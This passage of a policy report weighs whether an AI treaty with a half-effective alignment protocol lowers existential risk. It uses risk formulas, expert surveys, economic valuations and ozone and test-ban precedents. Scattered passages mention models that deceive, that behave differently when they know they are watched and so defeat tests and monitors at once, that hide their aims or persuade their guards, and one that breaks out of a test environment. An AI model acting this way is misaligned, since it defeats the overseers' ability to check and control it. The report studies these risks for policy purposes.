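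Scher and colleagues collect several expert estimates of the risk. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent, and Amodei has given a range of 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are personal judgements, and none concerns a protocol. If a protocol cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, the 10-point improvement would be smaller than the 15-point width of Amodei's range.

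The international body could take a narrower measurement by having one team train models with deliberate flaws, such as a habit of lying about security, and counting how many the regular testers found. If they found 80 out of 100, the body would know roughly how well its tests caught flaws of that kind, but not how well they would catch flaws that nobody knew how to plant. The result would still be useful for comparing two protocols, and probably more useful than asking experts to guess e.

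### Three meanings of "halves the risk"

Because no measurement lies behind it, people can use "half" for quite different claims. Take Bengio's 20 percent as the existential risk without a protocol:

| What the protocol does | Risk with the protocol | e |
|---|---|---|
| Has an even chance of working completely, otherwise does nothing | 0 or 20 percent, an average of 10 | ½ |
| Halves the chance of disaster from each new system, if there is one such system | 10 percent | ½ |
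| Halves the risk from loss of control, if that is half of the total | 15 percent | ¼ |

If the protocol has a 50 percent chance of working completely and otherwise does nothing, it would be extremely valuable to find out whether it works. A body that learned the protocol was useless could refuse every application, and the projects it controlled would pose no risk for as long as the refusals held. If one system arrives and no disaster follows, that is only weak evidence that the protocol works. This outcome is certain if the protocol works and 80 percent likely if it doesn't, so it raises the chance that the protocol works only from 50 percent to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 percent.

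A protocol that halves each system's chance of disaster, from 20 percent to 10, always does some good, so there is no unknown fact about whether it works. With two systems, the total risk is 19 percent instead of 36, slightly more than half, and the protocol's proportional advantage keeps shrinking as more systems follow.

The claim that a protocol halves only one source of risk is much weaker. If loss of control accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points, and misuse, war and the seizure of power by a small group account for the rest, the protocol removes 5 points and the total falls by a quarter. To reach an e of one half, it would have to eliminate the risk of loss of control. It might also increase the other risks, since a well-aligned model obeys whoever controls it, including someone who wants to seize power. If those risks rose from 10 points to 12, the total would be 17, only 15 percent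 below the original 20. But tests for dangerous skills and better protection of the weights should reduce misuse.

Loss of control may also account for much more than half of the total risk. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive most of the other large risks from AI, such as wars and engineered diseases, but not AI systems capable of permanently disempowering it. If loss of control were 90 percent of existential risk, a protocol that halved it would have an e of 0.45, which is almost the same as halving existential risk as a whole. Two governments that disagree about loss of control's share of the risk could sign the same protocol and expect very different benefits.

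### Whether alignment can half work

Some people would say that for a superintelligence, a half-effective protocol can only mean one with an even chance of complete success. Developers can switch off and retrain an existing model that misbehaves, but they could not count on doing so with a superintelligence, so a small flaw in its aims might be as deadly as a large one. The main premise of this argument comes from Scher and colleagues, who expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure.

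This premise alone does not establish the conclusion. A driver either survives a crash or doesn't, yet seat belts reduce the share of drivers who die. Similarly, a protocol could make any given superintelligence more likely to be aligned. Seat belts save some drivers and not others because crashes differ. The all-or-nothing view has to assume that superintelligences would all be aligned or misaligned for the same reason, such as whether anyone had learned how to give such a system the intended goals. The protocol would then either include that knowledge or not, and "half" would describe only people's uncertainty about whether it did.

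Anyone who holds this view may well think an even chance is too generous. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI to human values. An approval procedure can't require developers to use a method that doesn't exist.

The opposing view is that imperfect methods reduce risk more when they are combined. One of the principles in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is to combine several safeguards so that one can work where another fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the idea to each stage of a model's life. Developers contain the model in isolated environments during research, test its alignment and monitor it closely during internal use, and add protections against misuse and misalignment when they release it.

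How much this achieves depends on whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose there are three, and each misses half of all dangerous systems. If their failures are independent, one dangerous system in eight gets past all three. If they all have the same blind spot, half of the dangerous systems get through. There could also be a mix of shared and independent failures. If there is a 43 percent chance that a system can defeat all three at once, and otherwise each safeguard independently misses half, the share that gets through is 0.43 + 0.57 ÷ 8, which is also about one half. The success of a half-effective protocol could therefore depend partly on whether a system can defeat every safeguard at once, which is unknown, and partly on ordinary safeguards that each do some good.

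For existing systems, the evidence favours the view that combining safety methods protects better than relying on one. Training did not remove GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to deceive, but tests found it before release, so one safeguard made up for the failure of another. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it lets the company keep building models even though every method is imperfect, but that doesn't make the view wrong.

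It is much less certain that the safeguards would stay independent with a superintelligence. Alignment tests, monitoring and most safety cases all depend on the model behaving much the same when it thinks nobody is watching. A model that could reliably tell when it was being watched would weaken all three at once. Physical isolation depends less on the model behaving consistently, but a superintelligence might persuade or deceive the people enforcing it.

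The body could start work without settling the dispute. It could rely on combined safeguards for systems that people could still switch off, and refuse to approve any system that might defeat all the safeguards at once until there was much stronger evidence that it was aligned. But the body would have to recognise such a system in advance, probably from tests on weaker ones.

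## When halving the risk is better than unrestricted development

A treaty with an alignment protocol that halves the risk could still leave the world less safe than unrestricted development if the treaty misses too many projects or creates enough danger of its own. Comparing the two takes a short formula with four uncertain numbers.

### The break-even point

risk under the treaty = p × (1 − e × c) + t

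In this formula, p is the existential risk from AI under unrestricted development. As before, e is the protocol's effectiveness where developers follow it. Coverage, c, is the share of p that comes from projects the treaty reaches. The last term, t, is the existential risk the treaty adds, for instance through a war over enforcement or officials who abuse their new powers.

If p is 20 percent, e is one half and c is 0.8, then

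0.20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) + t = 0.12 + t

The risk falls from 20 percent to 12 percent plus t, so the treaty makes the world safer if t is below 8 percentage points. If p is only 2 percent, the risk falls to 1.2 percent plus t, and t has to stay below 0.8 points. In general, the treaty lowers the total risk when

t < p × e × c

| p | Break-even t if c is 0.8 | Break-even t if c is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
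| 2% | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 2 points | 0.75 points |
| 10% | 4 points | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 8 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 7.5 points |

With a coverage of 0.8, somebody who puts p at 20 percent would find a treaty that added 1 percentage point of risk well worth having, while somebody who puts p at 2 percent would find it slightly harmful, even if they agreed on everything else about it.

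Coverage, c, is a share of risk, so counting chips or countries can mislead. If inspectors monitored 99 percent of the world's AI chips, but a reckless secret project on the remaining 1 percent accounted for half the danger, c would be one half. The formula also assumes that projects outside the treaty are as dangerous as they would have been without it.

Both risks have to cover the same period. A treaty that collapses after ten years might halve the risk in that decade but hardly change the risk over the century. Simply adding t also slightly overstates its effect, because a disaster caused by the treaty makes no difference in a world that AI would have ended anyway. Correcting for this raises the break-even point in the first example from 8 points to about 9.

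Averaging the protocol's effectiveness across scenarios can also easily lead to an overestimate of e. For example, someone might think alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, p is 4 percent and the protocol removes nine tenths of the risk. If it is hard, p is 36 percent and the protocol removes one tenth. The average p is 20 percent, and the average effectiveness is one half. But the protocol removes 3.6 points in either case, which is 18 percent of the average risk, so e should be 0.18. With a coverage of 0.8, the break-even t is then less than 3 points instead of 8. Protocols probably work worst where the risk is highest, so this mistake would usually make a treaty look better than it is.

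### Estimates of the risk

People in the field call their estimate of this risk "p(doom)", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

The best-known estimates come from surveys of published AI researchers. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers and worded the question about extinction in several ways. In one version, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

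The newest wave surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024, and Grace and colleagues published the results in 2026. The median had doubled to 10 percent, according to *How It Could Go*, a Globaia page that collects such estimates.

The table compares the surveys with two other groups. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The last group is the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, before the event began. The break-even values again assume e = 0.5 and c = 0.8.

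| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate | Break-even t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.15 points |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 1.2 points |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2 or 6.5 points |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar, no date | Median 10% | 4 points |
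| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median about 50% | 20 points |

The mean in the 2023 survey is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A government that relied on the median would accept a treaty only if it added less than 2 points of risk, while one that relied on the mean would accept up to 6.5. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its high figure, though it was also asked a slightly different question and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

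Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 percent, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The break-even t is less than 0.004 points on LeCun's estimate and about 40 points on Yampolskiy's. Some of these people are estimating the chance of extinction and others the chance of a permanent loss of control, and they assume different government responses, but clearer definitions would hardly close a gap of that size.

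Many superforecasters seem to expect AI disasters but doubt that one would wipe out humanity, so a low estimate of extinction risk doesn't imply a belief that AI is harmless. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70 percent and the median expert at 62 percent. In the 2022 tournament, which had a different panel, the superforecasters' figure for extinction was only about an eighth of the experts'.

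Even 0.38 percent is not negligible by engineering standards. Globaia spreads it evenly over 75 years, which gives about 1 in 20,000 a year. It compares this with a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for an existing dam, whose failure would be only a local disaster.

More recent evidence shows growing concern but gives few new numbers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In September, a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Neither result measures how much a treaty would help.

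Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the *AI 2040* scenario, has estimated the risk with and without an international agreement. In July 2026 he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the United States and China carried out his plan, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Without such a plan, he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI. If that means a chance of at least 50 percent, and losing control is roughly the same outcome as total catastrophe, his plan removes at least 35 percentage points of risk, or 70 percent of the total, compared with 40 percent in this report's central case.

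Kokotajlo's plan is much more than an alignment protocol, though. It also includes a long delay, open research and new data centres placed where a rival could destroy them if the deal broke down. He designed the plan, so he may be too hopeful about it. He and his co-authors give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

MIT Sloan describes a study in which experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance on current trends, but only five if reasonable, cost-effective safety measures were in place.

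This suggests considerable faith in such measures, but it doesn't give a value for e. A risk that fell from 11 to 9 percent would drop off the list although little had changed, and a catastrophe of that size is far from existential.

### What a lower risk is worth

A treaty with a small enough t makes the world safer, but it might still cost more than the added safety is worth. Economists usually compare the two using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about that value when they write safety rules.

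The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same method to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But it is a single payment that protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He accepts that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

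By this method, a treaty that cut the risk from 2 percent to 1.2 percent would be worth $80,000 to each American, or $8,000 a year for ten years. Replacing every H100 with a more secure chip would cost about $120 billion, or about $350 per American. The cost of equipment alone is therefore unlikely to make a treaty too expensive.

How much a government should spend also depends on what the money achieves, and here Jones has to make assumptions. In his baseline, AI poses a 1 percent risk over the next decade. Spending can never remove more than half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If s is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

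1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^s)

The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, so s is 1.58 and the risk falls to 0.67 percent. That is a reduction of one third at an enormous price. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones varies the assumptions:

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
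| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with different values, in which the risk ranged from zero to 2 percent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1 percent would justify no spending.

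The figure of $100,000 for a 1 percent risk can't simply be multiplied for larger risks. For a 20 percent risk, that would give $2 million per person, or more than 23 years of GDP per person, which is more than most people could pay. The value of a statistical life is based on small risks, where the payment barely changes how people live. As payments grow, people have to give up more important things, so each extra dollar is a greater sacrifice. Jones's model accounts for this and for the first dollars spent doing the most good, so when he doubles the risk from 1 percent to 2 percent, the best level of spending rises by less than half.

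The value is also American. Most of the people a treaty would protect have much lower incomes than Americans and could pay far less, although their lives matter as much.

The later version of Jones's paper, a chapter in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, gives the same headline figures. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not name the right amount to spend but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He also raised the possibility of controlling advanced AI through international agreements and institutions, as governments have done with nuclear weapons.

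Jones's results are good evidence for spending more on safety, but weaker evidence for slowing AI down. He assumes that AI development goes ahead and calculates how much to spend on safety, so he leaves out the loss from postponing AI's benefits. In a 2024 paper he did include those benefits, and found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks if AI also made them live longer.

### The benefits that a treaty postpones

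In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) centres his argument on longer life. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that an aligned superintelligence might cure ageing and most of the diseases that kill them. Kokotajlo says that even his own plan amounts to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because refusing the operation is dangerous too.

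Bostrom's simplest calculation counts only people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, they have on average about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence immediately carries a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

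(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

However, this calculation compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, and most treaties would only delay it. Let m be the share of people who die each year while they wait. If only the survival of people now alive matters, a treaty that delays superintelligence by D years is worthwhile when

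(1 − risk under the treaty) × (1 − m)^D > 1 − p

Bostrom's model uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, or 2.5 percent, to match the 40 years of remaining life. The actual rate is much lower at present. A total of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, because most people are still far from old age. For delays of a few years, the model therefore makes waiting look about three times as deadly as it is. The table gives the longest worthwhile delay at each rate:

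| Risk without and with the treaty | If 2.5% die each year | If 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 12% | Nearly 4 years | Between 12 and 13 years |
| 20% and 16% (t is 4 points) | About 2 years | About 6 years |
| 2% and 1.2% | About 4 months | About 13 months |
| 2% and 1.6% (t is 0.4 points) | About 2 months | About 6 months |

So if p is 20 percent, even someone who cares only about people now alive could accept a half-effective treaty that delayed superintelligence by several years. If p is 2 percent, the same person should accept only a short delay. These limits assume that a safe superintelligence would end most deaths almost immediately. A longer delay would be worthwhile if new treatments took ten years to reach most people, or if the treaty allowed medical AI that saved many lives during the delay.

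Bostrom's more detailed models give similar results. When the initial risk is low, it is mostly best to go ahead as soon as possible. As the risk rises, the best delay grows, but it usually stays below ten years unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. Giving less weight to life in the distant future lengthens the best delay if life after superintelligence is no better than life today, but can shorten it if life becomes much better.

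The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so for many settings he recommends developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On that view, a treaty that halts training at 10^24 FLOP imposes the delay when it achieves relatively little, and a conditional treaty with a compulsory pause before use would do better.

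Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks a pause of a few months would probably not be enough even with expert-level AI systems doing the research, partly because a capable misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Developers might also have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence. Bostrom's case for a late, short pause depends on the burst of rapid safety progress, which he assumes without any measurement. A pause at the last moment also requires the body to keep the finished system away from anyone who wants to use it before the pause ends.

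Bostrom's models also include safety tests, which let developers go ahead early when a system passes repeatedly and wait longer when it fails. He assumes the tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A body with such tests could not tell whether its protocol had halved the risk, although it could still catch some of the worst systems.

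Delay would hurt old and seriously ill people most, because they might die during a five-year wait that a healthy 20-year-old would almost certainly survive. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off therefore usually favours an earlier date for superintelligence. But many old people care about their grandchildren, who have more to lose if it goes wrong.

The statistician Olle Häggström attacks the paper's conclusion in *Full speed ahead*, where he describes Bostrom as arguing for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom claims less than this criticism might suggest. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins with a warning that it leaves out important factors, and the largest of these is people who have not been born yet. Bostrom also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular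 policy.

### Circumstances that change the answer

Extinction would prevent the lives of all future generations, while a delay of a few years mostly harms people who are alive now. If future people count for ten times as much as the present population, a given cut in extinction risk can justify a delay about eleven times as long. At a p of 2 percent, the justifiable delay rises from about one year to about twelve. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be best on this view.

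Yet the weight given to future generations does not change the break-even value of t, because a disaster caused by the treaty would end the future as surely as one caused by AI. Concern for the future can therefore justify a slow treaty, but not one that adds more existential risk than it removes.

Low coverage does more damage than the formula suggests if a treaty pushes work towards people who take less care. With a p of 20 percent and a coverage of 0.8, outside projects account for 4 points of risk and covered projects for 8. The outside projects would have to become three times as dangerous before the total returned to 20. With a coverage of 0.4, outside projects account for 12 points and covered projects for 4, so the outside projects would only have to become one third more dangerous to cancel the treaty's benefit. The treaty could also make outside projects less dangerous, since those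 that copy the leaders would have less to copy.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, and they affect different parts of the formula. Rules that produce paperwork instead of safety lower e. If developers go underground or move to less cooperative states, c falls. If accusations of cheating lead to conflict, or governments later use the control apparatus for totalitarian ends, t rises. An exemption for national security could lower c and raise t by moving AI work into the armed forces, where inspectors would see less of it and a small group could more easily use it to seize power. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends, a danger left out of any calculation that stops at the end of the treaty.

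The value of t depends less on the chance of a war than on the chance of one that humanity never recovers from. If a treaty raised the chance of nuclear war by 2 points, and one such war in ten were existential, t would be 0.2 points. That is small compared with a break-even value of 8 points, but it is a quarter of the break-even value of 0.8 points when p is 2 percent. The treaty might also make war less likely by calming the race, and then this part of t would be negative.

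A war that humanity survived would not count in t, but it would still be a terrible loss. If the treaty raised the chance of nuclear war by 2 points and such a war killed a quarter of the world's population, the expected death toll would be 0.5 percent of the population. For people now alive, that would cancel more than half of the benefit of cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, but only a small part of the benefit of cutting it from 20 percent to 12 percent.

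Unrestricted development may also be the wrong comparison for the treaty. In Jones's baseline, very heavy spending removes a third of the risk without any treaty. If spending worked equally well on a risk of 20 percent, it would reduce it to about 13.3 percent, and the treaty's 12 percent would be only 1.3 percentage points lower, before counting t. Governments could do both, but the treaty's benefit would then be limited to reducing the risk that remained after the spending.

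If p is very high, a treaty can be better than unrestricted development and still leave the risk unacceptable. On Yampolskiy's estimate, a half-effective treaty with a coverage of 0.8 would cut the risk from 99.9 percent to about 60 percent. That is a large improvement, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not, so anyone who believed the estimate should prefer a halt if states could agree on one and enforce it.

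## Whether a partial agreement grows stronger or blocks a better one

A treaty can be better than unrestricted development and still not be good enough for long, because developers keep building new systems and each one brings its own chance of disaster. Suppose that every new generation of frontier AI carries a 10 percent risk. The chance that ten generations all pass safely is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the total risk is 65 percent. If an alignment protocol halves the risk to 5 percent per generation, the total falls to 40 percent. After thirty generations, however, it is 79 percent even with the protocol:

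| Generations | No protocol, 10% each | Protocol, 5% each | Protocol, 5% at first and a fifth less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 22% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 22% |

Twenty generations with the protocol are about as dangerous as ten without it, so the protocol gives people more time. Its lasting value depends on how they use that time. In the last column, safety research makes each generation a fifth less dangerous than the one before, and the total risk levels off at about 22 percent however many generations follow. With the same research but no protocol, it would level off at about 40 percent.

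These figures apply if each generation's risk is independent of the others. Halving the risk could also mean that the protocol has a 50 percent chance of working for every system and otherwise works for none. The total risk would then grow more slowly and could never pass 50 percent.

### How the gain can vanish

Developers may build faster because they feel protected by the protocol. Suppose that without it, ten generations would arrive in the next ten years, each with a 10 percent risk, for a total risk of 65 percent. If the protocol halves the risk of each generation but companies build twenty in that time, the total only falls to 64 percent. With fifteen generations it is 54 percent, and if the treaty also slowed development to five, it would be 23 percent. These figures assume that each generation is as big a step as before, since twenty small steps might be no more dangerous than ten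 large ones.

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when one feels safer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests language models for human biases, summarises the research on people. A 2000 review by Hedlund found the effect in some settings but not others. The effect depends on whether people notice the safety measure, how well they think it works, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation.

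All four conditions would probably hold for frontier developers. They would know which rules applied to them, and official approval would give them reason to think the rules worked. Faster releases bring in money, and companies choose their own pace unless a treaty limits it. But nearly all the research concerns injuries and illness, where the person who takes the risk also suffers much of the harm. A company that already ignores most of the danger to other people has less reason to react when that danger falls.

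A model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that the effect could be sudden. Two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same danger of disaster. They can go on racing forever only if the danger is low enough, so a protocol that halved it might make an endless race possible. Similarly, in the RAND model of two rival states, a state with less to lose from racing needs to be surer of its rival's restraint before it holds back.

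Competition may matter more than any feeling of safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, under three levels of maximum risk, were driven towards the unsafe choice by falling behind. If companies behave the same way, one developer that speeds up because it feels protected could make the others speed up too, even if they feel no safer. A simulated race is weak evidence about real companies, but it is a reason to limit the pace of development directly and not rely on safety tests alone.

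An industry can also escape a partial limit by growing wherever the limit does not apply. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. After the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, consumers boycotted CFC sprays and several governments restricted them. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) reports that emissions then stayed level until 1984, because producers made up for the lost sales by promoting new uses in aerospace and electronics. The boycott presumably kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, but limiting one use did not stop them from rising quickly over the next three years.

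Governments could also waste the gain by taking approval as proof of safety. An approved system would still carry half of its original risk, but a minister deciding whether to let it run a power grid may take "approved" to mean "safe". Governments might also spend less on alignment research or lose interest in stricter rules. A good record would make this more likely. If the risk is 5 percent per generation, there is about a 60 percent chance that ten generations pass without a disaster. After such a run, few people would listen to a warning that the protocol was only half effective.

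### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for a partial agreement that grew stronger is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, where "protocol" means a treaty that adds to an earlier one. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed it, and its first limits were modest. *Article 2*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth and eventually by half. It required only a freeze for halons, a related group of gases.

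The parties soon agreed in London to replace the planned cut of one half with a complete phase-out by 2000 (UNEP, *Annex I*, 1990). They later brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

| Where and when the parties decided | Limit on the main CFCs, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
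| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996 in developed countries |

Within five years, a plan to halve these gases by 1998 had become a plan to end their use in rich countries by 1996. The parties also extended the treaty from about a dozen substances to almost 100.

The Montreal Protocol's rules made it easier to strengthen. The original 50 percent cut would take effect unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. The parties could also tighten limits on substances already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, if that majority represented at least half of consumption. The new limits bound every party after six months, including those that had voted against them, and no parliament had to ratify them. The parties tightened limits this way six times between 1990 and 2007.

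They also had good reasons to use it. The US Environmental Protection Agency notes that new data after the signing showed more damage to the ozone layer than scientists had expected. Within about a month, researchers had found strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the ozone hole that opened over Antarctica each spring. UNEP's director then set up expert panels to advise on science, technology and costs, and they published their findings without political censorship.

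Substitutes were affordable as well. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, report that a team of experts assembled by the EPA in 1987 estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. But CFCs cost less than two dollars a kilogram, a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Many users eventually found that they did not need a similar chemical. By 2017, about 85 percent of the old uses had ended or switched to quite different methods.

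Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries for the extra cost of changing over. Large companies also came to support the treaty, although parts of the industry had spent years attacking the science, and one trade magazine had suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

Marco González, who co-wrote both histories, led the treaty's secretariat, so they may somewhat overstate the role of its institutions. Cheap substitutes probably mattered at least as much. Without them, a two-thirds vote to ban refrigerants would not have lasted long. But the voting rules let governments act on good news about substitutes within months, without negotiating another treaty.

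### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how a partial agreement can fail to grow stronger. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, as the public grew more afraid of radioactive fallout. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government expected the inspectors to be spies.

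By early 1963, much of the argument was about how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and the United States asked for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Burr and Montford report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that President John F. Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides had agreed on how to carry them out. In July, Khrushchev refused to allow any. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The negotiators then agreed in only ten days on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

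The treaty achieved its main practical aim. Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that it greatly reduced fallout, although France and China went on testing above ground until 1974 and 1980. This reduction mattered because the American government has tentatively estimated that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued that the country faced more risk without a test ban than with one.

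But nuclear testing went on underground. Yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) show that the three countries held 591 tests up to the end of 1963, or about 31 a year, and 1,199 between 1964 and 1992, or about 41 a year. The treaty did not necessarily cause the increase, because the armed forces wanted to keep testing anyway. However, Kennedy had won the support of American military leaders by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground tests also sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

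The treaty did not force governments to revisit the underground tests it had left out. The Centre for International Law's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) contains a promise to seek an end to all tests but no date for a review, and it lets each of the three original parties block an amendment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that scientists went on improving their methods of detecting tests, so the technical obstacle shrank. Yet the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* records that the United States strongly opposed a 1988 proposal by other states to extend the treaty to underground tests. Public demand for a full ban had fallen by then, and Kimball and Boese think the treaty's success had weakened it by ending the most visible part of the arms race.

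It is hard to know whether the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty blocked a better one. Five years of talks on a full ban on nuclear tests had failed, so the alternative may well have been no treaty and more fallout. The negotiators' clearest mistake was leaving no way to add underground tests to the treaty once they became easier to detect.

### Which precedent frontier AI resembles

| Condition | Ozone, 1987 | Nuclear tests, 1963 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
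|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Affordable | None that the armed forces accepted | Existing models and specialised AI, for some uses |
| Visible harm | Grew clearer after signing | Largely removed by the treaty | Incidents, but no agreed measure of existential risk |
| What is hard to check | Little, since nearly all major producers joined | Underground tests | Secret projects, research and the use of existing models |
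| Who can block stricter limits | More than a third of the parties | Any of three governments | Either of two governments, in the MIRI draft |
| Companies and laboratories | Many came to support a phase-out | Weapons laboratories received more money | Some want common limits, but they earn money from new models |

Frontier AI has more in common with nuclear testing than with ozone depletion, mainly because it involves military rivalry and is difficult to inspect. Existing models can do much of what people want from AI, but they can't replace more capable ones for a government that wants to be ahead of its rival. AI also has no equivalent of the ozone hole, which was frightening and measurable but gave people time to respond. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment may serve as a warning, but governments can disagree about what it means.

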